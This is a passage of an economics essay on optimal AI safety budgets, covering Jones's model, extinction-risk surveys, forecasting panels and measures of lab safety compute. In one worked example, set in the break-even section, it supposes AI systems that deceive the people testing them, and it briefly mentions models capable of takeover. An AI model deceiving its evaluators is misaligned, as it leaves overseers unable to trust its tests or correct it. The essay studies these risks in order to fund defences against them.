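With θ at 1 or above, total welfare is infinite only if the effective discount rate is zero or less. Under the formula, a 90 percent chance of infinite welfare is then worth as much as infinite welfare for certain. One solution is to use the limit of the cutoff as the rate approaches zero, which is 94 percent under log utility and zero with θ at 1.5. Another is to acknowledge that humanity will always face some risk of extinction, since even a hazard of 0.1 percent a year makes total welfare finite.

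### Very long lives and very patient planners

Jones found an exception to the rule that patience makes a planner with bounded utility more cautious. If the AI halves mortality as well as delivering infinite consumption, lowering the discount rate raises the cutoff at θ = 2 from 30 percent to 91 percent, the same as the cutoff at θ = 3.

In this example, Jones sets ρ − b at −0.45 percent. Without the AI, mortality of 1 percent brings the effective discount rate to 0.55 percent. The AI halves mortality, which lowers the rate to 0.05 percent and makes the number of discounted years of life eleven times as large. At θ = 2, total welfare is 14,000 with the AI and about 1,230 without it, so the planner would accept a 91 percent chance of extinction to get the AI.

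Most of those extra years belong to people who would otherwise never exist. Suppose births and deaths are both 1 percent a year without the AI, so the population is constant, and that with the AI the population grows by half a percent a year forever. Half of the welfare in the AI world then comes more than 1,386 years from now, when there would be about a thousand times as many people as today, or more than 8 trillion.

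Jones argues that permanent population growth "is not important" here and points to his example with fixed births, in which doubling lifespans is worth up to a 50 percent risk of extinction.

The example shows that a patient planner may accept a large risk even if the population doesn't grow forever. But the acceptable risk can't exceed 50 percent unless richer lives also add welfare, so the example doesn't justify the 91 percent figure. If people had fewer children, so that the population grew no faster than before, the cutoff at θ = 2 would fall to 3.1 percent, the figure for infinite consumption alone.

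People now alive wouldn't accept a 91 percent risk for their own sake either. Someone who doesn't discount their own future and faces a 1 percent yearly risk of death can expect to live 100 more years, and halving that yearly risk would give them 200. If consumption also became infinite, the highest extinction risk they would accept is 52 percent. Accepting a higher risk depends on valuing the creation of extra people.

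### Giving future people some weight

In his 2025 paper on safety budgets, Jones adds future people cautiously. He counts one future generation, the same size as the present population. Since the average American alive today is about 40 and has used up half of a normal lifespan, he values each newborn's life at twice as much. He describes the result as tripling the value at stake, and the best budget rises from 15.8 to 29.5 percent of GDP. (The 29.5 percent actually implies a factor of about 3.7, because he shortens the lives of people now alive to allow for the ten-year wait but doesn't shorten those of newborns.)

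Those budgets count the lost consumption in only one of the ten years. The best budget is zero if the planner counts the loss every year, puts the chance of extinction at 1 percent, and considers only living people. It becomes positive once the planner also counts about half a future generation. The table extends this calculation to more future generations.

| Future generations counted | Best budget (% of GDP a year) | Risk that remains |
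|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00% |
| 1 | 4.9 | 0.86% |
| 10 | 27 | 0.58% |
| 100 | 49 | 0.52% |
| 1 million | 97 | 0.50% |

In the last row, the average American would live on about $1,500 a year for a decade. This lowers the risk of extinction by less than 0.02 percentage points compared with the row above. The planner considers the sacrifice worthwhile because so many future lives depend on avoiding extinction.

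### The argument that the long future dominates everything

Someone who takes the long future seriously could accept the million generations in the last row. About 130 million people are born each year. If that continued for a million years, 130 trillion more people would be born. Lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million would then, in expectation, save about 8,000 living people and make possible the lives of 130 million future people.

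The argument depends on three premises: that the expected number of future people is enormous, that their lives will be good on average, and that a future with more good lives is better. It also requires a discount rate on welfare very close to zero. At 1 percent a year, everything after the next thousand years carries less than one part in 20,000 of the total weight.

Shulman and Thornley think governments shouldn't build policy on this argument. Many people reject the idea that it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed, and the argument demands too much of people alive now. A government that accepted it might pay researchers large salaries to stop working on technologies with even a tiny risk. It might build underground colonies whose residents were permanently cut off from the world and trained to rebuild civilization. To pay for all this, it would have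 to raise taxes and cut Social Security, medical care, parks and the arts, and voters would vote it out.

Shulman and Thornley's objection is about democratic politics and doesn't settle whether the argument is true. Someone convinced by the three premises could reply that voters are wrong, but would still need policies that voters accept. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce the risk almost as much as following the argument would.

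### What living people would pay for

Shulman and Thornley consider a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, which they expect to cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They assume that the package would lower the chance of a global catastrophe this decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, where a global catastrophe is an event that kills at least 5 billion people.

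Since the world has fewer than 9 billion people, the package lowers each American's risk of death by at least five-ninths of that, or about 0.055 points. Across 330 million Americans, that saves an expected 181,500 lives. At $7 million each, the low end of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.

The authors then discount the benefit at 7 percent a year, as if the government paid the whole cost now and all the benefit came in ten years. That leaves $646 billion, well above the cost. About 80 percent of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive, so the benefit to them alone is around $517 billion. With a discount rate of 3 percent, a value of $11.8 million per life and a risk reduction of 0.5 points, which the authors consider more realistic, the benefits are over twenty times the cost.

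Shulman and Thornley apply these monetary discount rates to lives whose dollar value they hold constant. For the reasons above, this makes the benefits look smaller than they are. The calculation is therefore much more vulnerable to error in the assumed reduction in risk than to the choice of discount rate. If we count only living Americans and keep the harshest assumptions, the package breaks even at a reduction of 0.077 percentage points, not far below the assumed 0.1. Shulman and Thornley defend their assumption by imagining many worlds that fit our present evidence. They find it plausible that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them, but they don't derive this from data.

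Shulman and Thornley's optimism about what money can achieve also explains why they favor spending when Jones's corrected baseline does not support it. At an extinction risk of 1 percent, Jones's formula predicts that spending $40 billion a year would reduce the risk by about 0.005 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley assume a reduction about twenty times as large for the same spending, though theirs covers three dangers together and includes catastrophes that some people survive.

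Most of the money in their package goes to preventing pandemics. They allow at most $10 billion over the decade for AI safety and governance. That averages $1 billion a year, about 1 percent of the $100 billion a year that Jones has more recently said is easy to justify. On the same harsh assumptions, $10 billion is worth spending if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by about one in 50,000.

Their claim that cost-benefit analysis would reduce the risk almost as much as a policy based on the long-term future also depends on cheap, effective measures being available. A government acting for living people would adopt those measures first, and later spending would achieve much less. In Jones's formula, this is roughly true when the risk is high. At an extinction risk of 10 percent, living people would pay to remove two-thirds of the reducible risk. At 1 percent, they would pay nothing, so any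 reduction would have to be motivated by concern for future people.

Shulman and Thornley would budget for that concern according to what citizens are willing to pay for it. If each American would give $5 a year to protect humanity's long-term future, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges where survivors of a catastrophe could rebuild. The amount might grow if people thought more about it. In a survey they cite, 23 percent of respondents judged human extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50 percent when the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77 percent when they told people to suppose that future life would be much better than today's.

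### If the danger never ends

The philosopher David Thorstad raises a different objection to the long-future argument. Many people who make the argument also believe that the risk of extinction this century is high. If the risk stays high in later centuries, humanity probably won't last long even if it survives this one, so there is much less future to save.

Suppose that every century has the same risk of extinction, r, and that each century humanity survives is worth one unit. Once humanity has survived this century, the expected value of this century and all later ones is

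1 + (1 − r) + (1 − r)² + … = 1/r

If every century carries the same extinction risk r and is equally valuable, surviving this century is worth an expected 1/r centuries of value. Removing all of this century's risk raises the chance of surviving it by r, so the expected gain is r × 1/r, or exactly one century's worth of value. The gain is the same whether r is 1 percent or 50 percent, because a higher risk means more danger to remove now but a shorter expected future afterwards.

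The most common reply is that the risk will not stay the same. Humanity may be living through a "time of perils", in which it has dangerous technologies but not yet the wealth or knowledge to control them. One reason to expect the danger to fall is that richer societies will spend more on safety, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue. Another is that a well-aligned AI might protect people from later threats. Growiec and Prettner go further and assume that an aligned AI that accepts correction would bring no extinction risk.

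Shulman and Thornley's combined figure for the risk from AI, pandemics and nuclear war this century is 17 percent. If the risk then fell to 0.1 percent in every later century, surviving this century would be worth 1,000 centuries, and removing this century's risk would be worth 170. These values are this high only if the risk falls far and soon. If it stayed at 17 percent for the next ten centuries before dropping, removing this century's risk would be worth only about 27 centuries.

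However, the case for spending doesn't require confidence that the risk will fall. Even a one-in-ten chance that it drops to 0.1 percent right after this century would make removing this century's risk worth about 18 centuries. I think this is a strong reply to the claim that survival has modest value, but it makes the case for spending depend on the minority of futures that are very long. The argument came to require extreme sacrifices in the same way.

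Future people also carry considerable weight under Thorstad's objection. At a constant extinction risk of 17 percent a century, humanity could expect to last about another 540 years, enough for roughly six more generations of the present size. If a planner counted those people equally and did not discount their welfare, optimal spending in the corrected version of Jones's model would be about 22 percent of GDP a year at a 1 percent risk of extinction from AI. If the planner counted only living people, it would be zero at that risk.

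## Which probability of extinction should go into the calculation?

In the corrected version of Jones's budget model, the planner spends nothing on safety if the chance of extinction is 1 percent, and 15.8 percent of GDP a year if it is 10 percent. Published estimates of the risk include both figures and range from well below 1 percent to well above 10 percent.

### Surveys of AI researchers

The estimates of 5 and 10 percent that Jones cites come from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. One group of respondents estimated how likely it was that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was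 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent.

Another group, asked only about disasters that happen because humans can't control advanced AI, gave a median of 10 percent. This narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one that contains it, so the difference must come from the wording or from chance differences between the two groups.

AI Impacts ran its latest round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The median answer to the broad question had risen to 10 percent and the mean to 18.3 percent, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site. Only 10 percent of the people invited replied. AI Impacts also thinks the survey underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less in the venues from which it drew its names. Selection could also push the answers the other way, since *Artificial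 General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve.

People recruited in other ways can give much higher numbers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of around 50 percent to nearly the same question among the audience at a Harvard event on the subject. The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent. His job gives him relevant knowledge, but people who already fear AI are also more likely to take such a job.

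### Forecasting tournaments and panels

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity from June to October 2022. It recruited experts on those threats and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the median estimates of extinction by 2100 from any cause as 6 percent for the experts and 1 percent for the superforecasters. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3 percent for the experts and 0.38 percent for the superforecasters. The tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

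The institute now surveys a standing panel. It left catastrophic risk out of the first rounds in 2025 and asked about it in May and June 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of the world's population within five years. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article, gives the panel's medians for a catastrophe of that size caused by AI. The experts put it at 0.3 percent by 2030, 2 percent by 2050 and 5 percent by 2100. The superforecasters' figures were 0.1, 0.88 and 2.4 percent. (On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the figure for 2100 was about 4 percent in 2023.)

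| Who answered | Year | What AI would have to cause | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | None | 5% |
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | 2024 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | None | 10% |
| Tournament experts | 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| Tournament superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
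| Panel experts | 2026 | Death of over 10% of people | 2100 | 5% |
| Panel superforecasters | 2026 | Death of over 10% of people | 2100 | 2.4% |

### What Jones's p means

Jones's p is a one-time risk of extinction, usually ten years away, in a world that spends nothing on safety. None of the surveys measured exactly that, and averaging the last column of the table would not produce it.

People who survive disempowerment might still have lives worth living, so disempowerment counts as a smaller welfare loss than extinction in the planner's calculation. AI Impacts combined the two in a single question, so its results don't show how much of the 10 percent is extinction.

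The panel's figures are easier to convert. A 5 percent chance that AI kills between 10 and 100 percent of humanity gives each person between a 0.5 and a 5 percent chance of being killed. The planner counts only expected deaths, so the equivalent extinction risk is in the same range. But "catastrophe" can also mean something far smaller. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, set the threshold at a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10 percent chance of reaching that threshold by 2030, which is not evidence of a 10 percent risk of extinction.

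The deadlines matter because Jones's planner is protecting people alive now, whose average age is about 40. If an estimate covers the risk up to 2100, much of that risk would fall after most of them had died. The panel's experts placed less than half of their estimated risk before 2050.

Forecasters also have to guess how fast AI will advance. When the institute told its experts to assume slow progress up to 2030, their median probability of a catastrophe by 2100 was 2 percent. The median was 10 percent when it told them to assume rapid progress, with AI matching or surpassing the best humans at mental and physical work. The second figure is more relevant to a planner deciding whether to deploy transformative AI, because the first mostly applies to a world without it.

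The 23 percent that the institute published in 2025 for rapid progress can't be used to weight the two figures by the chance of each scenario. It looked like the chance of the rapid scenario, but the institute had asked panelists what share of the panel would later say that this scenario fitted best. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP* pointed this out, and the institute corrected the report.

A forecast also takes into account the safety measures the forecaster expects. Some panelists thought that smaller disasters would lead governments to impose protections before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. A planner who did nothing because these panelists' estimates were low would undermine the assumption behind them. Jones's p should therefore be higher than an ordinary forecast of the same event, though nobody has measured by how much.

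### Acting on a disagreement

Suppose that the planner has converted the estimates to a common definition and still can't tell who is right. She gives half the weight to a risk of 0.4 percent, roughly what the superforecasters said in 2022, and half to a risk of 10 percent. Let x be the fraction of the risk that remains after safety spending. If x is the same in both cases, the chance of survival is

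½ × (1 − 0.004x) + ½ × (1 − 0.10x) = 1 − 0.052x

A planner who was certain that the risk was 5.2 percent would get the same expression. The cost of the spending doesn't depend on who is right either, so the two planners choose the same budget, which is 8.7 percent of GDP a year in the corrected model. The deployment decision works the same way. With θ = 2 and no improvement in mortality, Jones's cutoff was 4.9 percent, so the uncertain planner would narrowly turn the AI down, even though she thinks it quite possible that the risk is only 0.4 percent.

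The best budget therefore depends on the mean probability, and using the median can give the wrong answer. If the planner gave 70 percent of the weight to the lower estimate, the median would be 0.4 percent, which would justify no spending. But the mean would be about 3.3 percent, and the best budget would be 3.7 percent of GDP.

When estimates differ widely, their mean depends mostly on the high ones. For *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI. The worried participants put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the skeptics put it at 0.12 percent. If we treat both figures as extinction risks, the planner would start spending once she gave the worried group about 11 percent of the weight. That threshold would barely change if the skeptics had said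 zero.

But the mean in this rule is an average over the planner's own uncertainty, and a headcount of survey respondents may be a poor guide to it. If one respondent in twenty answers 100 percent, that answer alone adds five points to the survey mean, however weak or strong the reasons for it. People who combine forecasts often use the geometric mean of the odds instead, which gives very high answers less influence. For forecasts of 0.4 and 10 percent, it gives 2.1 percent, just below the 2.4 percent at which spending begins. This method makes sense if both forecasters are estimating the same underlying risk with some random error, while the ordinary mean is right if one of them has the correct model of the situation and the other doesn't. The disagreement about AI looks more like the second case, which favors the ordinary mean, but the planner still has to choose how much weight to give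 each forecast.

She also has to ask whether the people who see a high risk think that money would help. The calculation above assumed that spending removes the same share of the risk whoever is right. Suppose instead that the people who say 10 percent believe only a tenth of the risk is reducible, because alignment is so hard, while the people who say 0.4 percent believe nine-tenths of it is. The reducible risk is then 1 percent on the first view and 0.36 percent on the second, which averages 0.68 percent if the two views get equal weight. Multiplying the average risk of 5.2 percent by the average reducible share of a half would wrongly give 2.6 percent. Spending begins at a reducible risk of about 1.2 percent, so the best budget drops from 8.7 percent of GDP to zero.

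### One budget for ten million possibilities

Jones's average of 8.1 percent of GDP comes from 10 million random draws of the model's values, each with its own best budget.

Each of those budgets is right for a planner who learns the true values before deciding. A real planner has to pick one budget without knowing them. She would average the welfare that each possible budget produces over all the draws and choose the budget with the highest average.

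With Jones's published model and his own distributions, the single best budget is about 10.6 percent of GDP. (This figure and the ones below are new calculations.) It is higher than 8.1 percent, the average of the best budgets for each draw, because that average ignores how much harm each possible mistake does. Spending 10 percent of GDP wastes some consumption in a draw where safety money does little good, but spending nothing does far more harm in a draw where the risk is high and the money works.

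When the model counts the lost consumption in every year, the error goes the other way. The best budgets for the separate draws then average roughly half a percent of GDP, but the single best budget is zero, because the first dollar buys safety worth only 49 cents on average. In draws where spending isn't worthwhile, the best budget is zero because a budget can't be negative, so the average of the budgets doesn't reflect the losses that spending would cause in those draws.

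Drawing p evenly from 0 to 2 percent gives the planner the same answer as fixing it at 1 percent, because welfare depends on the mean of p. The budget therefore depends on where Jones centers the range. If p runs from 0 to 10 percent, its mean is 5 percent, and the single best budget in the corrected model is about 4.3 percent of GDP. The means in the AI Impacts surveys are more than three times that 5 percent, although they include disempowerment and have no deadline.

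### Are the numbers too poorly grounded to use?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2024 that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. In their view, a probability should rest on how often similar events have happened or on a well-tested theory of how the event would come about. An insurer can count past car crashes, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path. Extinction by AI has no past cases and no such theory, so forecasts of it are hunches expressed as numbers. The objection also applies to superforecasters, because a good record on elections and inflation can't show whether someone can tell a risk of 0.1 percent from one of 1 percent.

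Survey results give some support to this view. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public about extinction from AI, the median was 5 percent with one form of the question and 1 in 15 million with another. In the latest AI Impacts survey, a quarter of the researchers gave 1 percent or less and a quarter gave 25 percent or more. Hanania concludes from this in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that the field can't agree on anything. In a newspaper survey of 50 Nordic researchers and experts, described in Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors put the risk by 2050 at 60 to 80 percent, while others said that too little was known to give a figure. Heidy Khlaaf, who once worked on safety at OpenAI and is now the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, says in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse,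 according to some researchers* that scientific claims have to be open to disproof, and that people who predict extinction offer too little detail for anyone to test.

A government can't avoid the question by refusing to estimate the probability of extinction. If it spends nothing on alignment, it is acting as though the reducible risk were small. Poor evidence doesn't make a small risk more likely than a large one. Narayanan and Kapoor advise preferring policies that would help across a wide range of estimates, including very low ones. Better defenses against pandemics and cyberattacks, for example, are probably worth having whatever one thinks of AI.

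That advice works for cheap measures with other benefits, but it can't determine the size of a large budget. One reader commented under Hanania's essay that extinction risks of 2 and 17 percent call for much the same policies. In the corrected model, though, justified spending rises from zero at a 2 percent risk to about a fifth of GDP at 17 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody should trust a calculation that precise when its inputs are this vague. Their argument applies less to a break-even test, where the planner asks whether a particular program could plausibly reduce the risk by enough to justify its cost. For a program costing $100 billion a year, the break-even reduction was 0.043 percentage points. People still have to judge whether the program would achieve that, but they don't have to agree on the total risk first.

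### Tiny probabilities and vast stakes

A known weakness of expected-value reasoning is that it can let tiny chances of enormous outcomes override everything else, which philosophers call fanaticism. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an unarmed mugger who asks for your wallet and promises to return tomorrow with a huge reward. You think he is almost certainly lying, but however small a chance you give him of keeping his promise, he can name a reward large enough that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. Some see the case for spending on extinction risk as another example of fanaticism.

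The objection is weak when the planner counts only people now alive. Each of them can lose at most the rest of one life, worth about $6.8 million after Jones's adjustments. Removing a one-in-a-million chance of extinction is therefore worth at most about $7 a person, whatever we assume about the future.

Probabilities of 1 to 10 percent are not tiny. An American's lifetime chance of dying in a car crash is about 1 percent, and wearing a seat belt is not considered fanatical. A given budget does change the probability of extinction by much less than that. In the corrected baseline with p at 1 percent, $100 billion a year lowers the risk by only about 1 in 9,000. But people wear seat belts even for ten-mile trips, when the chance of death they are guarding against is around one in ten million.

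Fanaticism becomes a problem when the planner counts the distant future. If she includes a million future generations, she starts spending on safety once p reaches about 1 in 110 million, compared with 1 in 42 when she counts only living people. Nobody can tell a risk of 1 in 110 million from zero, so the assumed number of future people determines whether she spends. A planner with log utility faces the same problem when deciding whether to deploy, because a large enough gain in consumption can outweigh almost any risk.

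### Guarding against the worst plausible estimate

A planner who distrusts all the probabilities might refuse to average them. In 1989, the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler set out conditions under which someone would judge each option by its worst expected result across all the probabilities they consider possible. Welfare falls as p rises at every budget, so her worst case is the highest plausible p. If the plausible range runs from 0.4 to 10 percent, she spends 15.8 percent of GDP a year, compared with 8.7 percent for the planner who averages. She also rejects any AI whose highest plausible risk is above the cutoff.

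Using the highest plausible probability may suit an irreversible decision better than averaging does, since it doesn't require weights that nobody can defend. But whoever sets that maximum controls the answer. If the planner treated the Nordic professors' 80 percent as plausible, she would spend about 37 percent of GDP a year, however many researchers disagreed.

The rule may not even favor spending if the planner applies it consistently. The planner is also unsure how much of the risk money can remove, so preparing for the worst case means assuming both the most dangerous AI and the least effective safety research. Even with p at 10 percent, the best budget is zero if less than about 12 percent of the risk is reducible.

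Minimizing regret is a less extreme rule. For each budget, the planner calculates how much welfare she would lose by not choosing the best budget for the true p, first if p is 0.4 percent and then if it is 10 percent. She picks the budget whose larger loss is smallest. If half of the risk is reducible, that budget is about 6.7 percent of GDP a year, compared with 8.7 percent from averaging. A cautious rule can therefore lower the safety budget as well as raise it.

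## How much risk can safety spending remove?

Researchers have asked thousands of people how likely AI is to cause extinction. The best safety budget depends just as much on how far a given sum would lower that probability, which nobody has measured. Jones assumes that half of the risk is reducible and that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the reducible part, but both numbers are guesses. An easier approach is to start from a program's cost and calculate how much risk it would have to remove to be worth the money.

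### The break-even reduction

At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion, so a $1 billion program pays for itself if it lowers the chance of extinction by about 3 in 10 million. Spending 1% of US GDP for one year, about $290 billion, pays for itself if it lowers the chance by about 9 in 100,000. If the danger is ten years away and each remaining life is worth $6.8 million, both reductions have to be about 50% larger.

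These are small fractions of the total risk. If the extinction probability p is 5 percent, the $1 billion has to remove about 1/170,000 of that risk, and the $290 billion has to remove about 1/600.

A program can pass this test and still not be the best use of the money. A reader of Impatient_Longtermist's *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (2025; an OOM is a factor of ten), a forum post about Jones's paper, noted that the best global health charities save a life for about $5,000. At that price, $1 billion would save 200,000 lives. To save as many people in expectation, counting everyone in the world, the same sum spent on AI safety would have to lower extinction risk by about 1 in 40,000, some eighty times the American break-even figure. A donor choosing between the two causes should use this stricter test, but the American one is enough for a government that would otherwise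 spend the money at home, at the usual American price for saving a life.

### What could count as evidence?

For some dangers, a government can use past events to estimate the benefit of reducing the risk. Shulman and Thornley note that pandemics as damaging as Covid have occurred about once a century, which suggests a yearly risk of 1 percent. Covid cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly risk to 0.8 percent would be worth $32 billion a year. They give no comparable calculation for AI, and don't estimate separately how much risk the AI spending they propose would remove.

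No experiment could detect a change of 3 in 10 million in the chance of something that can happen only once. The evidence has to come in pieces. Suppose that p is 5 percent and that a tenth of this risk comes from AI systems that deceive the people testing them. A $1 billion program has a 10 percent chance of finding a remedy that nobody would otherwise have found in time. If it succeeds, there is a 10 percent chance that the company building the dangerous system uses the remedy and that it works. The program then lowers the risk by

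5% × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.005 percentage points

That is about 170 times the break-even reduction. Even if each of the three fractions were 2 percent, the program would still just pay for itself.

Researchers can test parts of this chain, for example by measuring how often a model deceives people before and after a new kind of training, and outsiders can check whether companies adopt that training. But nobody can yet test whether a remedy that works on today's models would work on one capable of taking over. Modest errors in each guess also produce a large error when the guesses are multiplied, so researchers can use a calculation like this to show that a program is plausibly worth funding, but not to set its budget.

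### The shape of the curve

The best budget depends on how quickly the returns to spending fall. In Jones's formula, each dollar removes the same share of the remaining reducible risk, so the first dollar has a limited return and the best budget can be zero.

Suppose instead that each 1 percent rise in spending cuts the risk by a fixed η percent. Doubling spending from $1 million to $2 million then lowers the risk by the same proportion as doubling it from $1 billion to $2 billion. Because the first dollars spent reduce the risk so much, some spending is always worthwhile.

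The best budget is easy to derive. Let X be total spending and V the value of remaining life, both in years of GDP. Raising X by 1 percent costs 0.01 × X. It also cuts the risk by η percent, which is worth 0.01 × η × p × V. The cost and the benefit are equal when

X = η × p × V

With η at 0.05, p at 5 percent and V at 122, the budget X is 0.305 years of GDP, or about 3 percent of GDP a year for ten years. If η is 0.01, the budget falls to 0.6 percent a year.

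In this formula, p is the risk that remains when the planner spends the best budget. If 5 percent is instead the risk at today's much lower spending, raising spending to the best budget, about 2 percent of GDP a year, would reduce the risk to between 3 and 4 percent. The formula makes the risk infinite when spending is zero, so it can only describe increases from an existing budget.

There is little evidence for any value of η. Jones's minimum of 0.01 is a guess. His full model implies a value of 0.275 at the baseline budget, and between 0.06 and 0.70 in his other cases, but those values depend on the curve he assumed and the very large budgets that are optimal in his model. On the same curve, η is only about 0.00001 when total spending is $1 billion.

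Jones calibrates the effectiveness of spending at one year's GDP, about $29 trillion. This barely constrains the estimated effect of the first few billion dollars, because many curves pass through the same point. The next table compares his curve with an alternative in which the reducible risk that remains is (1 + spending in billions of dollars)^(−0.0675). Under both curves, spending one year's GDP removes half of the reducible risk.

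| Total spent | Reducible risk removed, Jones's curve | Reducible risk removed, alternative curve |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.002% | 4.6% |
| $10 billion | 0.02% | 15% |
| $100 billion | 0.2% | 27% |
| $1 trillion | 2.4% | 37% |
| One year's GDP | 50% | 50% |
| Ten years' GDP | 99.9% | 57% |

The two curves differ by a factor of about 1,900 over the first $1 billion. If half of the risk is reducible and p is 1 percent, the best budget is zero on Jones's curve (once the lost consumption counts in every year) and about 0.26 percent of GDP a year on the alternative. If p is 5 percent, the best budget is 8.3 percent of GDP on Jones's curve and 1.2 percent on the alternative. So a planner who expects early spending to reduce risk at low cost should spend something even when the risk is low, but much less than a planner who uses Jones's curve when the risk is high.

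The alternative is more plausible if researchers can pick out the best projects and do those first. Jones's curve would be more accurate if no cheap projects existed. Alignment might also be an all-or-nothing problem, in which half a solution removes almost none of the risk. The first billions would then achieve little, and the planner should either spend enough to have a real chance of solving the problem or spend nothing.

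Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that divides its computing power among customers, safety research and capability research, meaning work that makes AI more powerful. In the model, raising the safety share from 5 percent to about 15 percent by taking computing power from customers lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 58 percent. This implies an η of about 0.24, close to Jones's baseline. The agreement is not evidence that either figure is right, because Gan set the productivity of safety research to match a judgment by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that a more careful approach would lower the risk from 75 to 40 percent. Gan also assumed, rather than measured, how fast the returns to safety computing diminish.

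### What the world spends now

Nobody seems to have published a reliable total for AI safety spending in 2025 or 2026. In a post, Impatient_Longtermist puts global spending in 2024 at just over $100 million, without giving a source or saying what the figure includes. Impatient_Longtermist then compares this figure with Jones's published budgets to claim that safety is underfunded by a factor of more than a thousand, so the claim has the same problem with units as those budgets.

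The known amounts of safety spending are small. Shulman and Thornley mention $20 million in grants for AI safety research from the US National Science Foundation in 2023. Among private funders, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn supports, distributed about $34 million in 2025, though not all of it went to AI.

Companies may now spend far more than this. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) includes figures on how the company divides its computing power. Safety work received about 6 percent of the computing power used for AI research in a sample week, as Soni reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. For research that AI systems carried out themselves, the share was 12 percent. The week was July 13–20, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones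 para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026), and safety work included alignment, evaluations and interpretability (research into how models work internally).

Citing Anthropic's financial filings, Gan reports that the company spent $5.56 billion on computing and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, and that at most 27 percent of its computing spending in the first half of the year went to serving paying customers. If research took between half and three-quarters of the second-quarter bill, a 6 percent share of that for safety would be roughly $170 million to $250 million a quarter, or $0.7 billion to $1 billion a year. This estimate leaves out salaries and applies one week's share to a different period, but it suggests that one company's safety computing now costs several times the 2024 figure for the whole world.

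The 6 percent could understate the effort going into safety, because Anthropic counted work that helped safety and capabilities equally as capability work, and because safety research usually needs less computing power than training a large model. Even so, the figure is far below what some people have asked for or promised. In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had then secured, over four years, to aligning superintelligent AI. In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose moving computing power out of capability research. In their illustration, the share of a company's computing power that goes to other research, including safety, rises from 4 to 11 percent.

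All of these sums are small next to the industry's investment in data centers and chips, which Epoch AI puts at close to $1 trillion a year.

Better figures would require companies to count the same things. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that companies regularly report how much computing power goes to capability research, safety research and customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. The auditors would need a definition of safety work. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) think the boundary between capability research and other work is too fuzzy to classify every activity correctly. They would rather count some harmless work as capability research than let companies relabel capability research as safety.

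### How quickly could spending grow?

In Jones's model, a dollar spent in the first year is at least as useful as one spent in the tenth. In practice, there would be too few researchers to make good use of a sudden rise in funding. At $150 an hour, the rate experienced safety researchers received in one recent study, 1 percent of US GDP would employ nearly a million of them full-time for a year. There are nowhere near that many, and training more takes years. In the meantime, much of the money would go to higher salaries for existing researchers and to weaker projects.

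Other fields have had this problem. The US Congress doubled the National Institutes of Health's budget between 1998 and 2003. Universities hired scientists and built laboratories, and when the growth stopped, a smaller share of grant applications succeeded than before the doubling.

Suppose the world could usefully spend $1 billion on AI safety this year, and that this amount doubled each year. It could then spend $31 billion over five years, or about $1 trillion over ten, with almost 90 percent of the ten-year total in the last three years. In the corrected version of Jones's model, with p at 5 percent and the danger five years away, the planner would want to spend about $24 trillion. So if the danger is close, the limit on useful spending may matter much more than the willingness to pay. The limit is also a reason to start early, because this year's spending trains people who could put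 next year's money to use.

Some safety work also makes AI more capable. Training a model to follow instructions reliably, for example, makes it safer but also more useful, and could bring dangerous systems sooner. The curves above leave this effect out, because in both of them more spending always lowers the risk.

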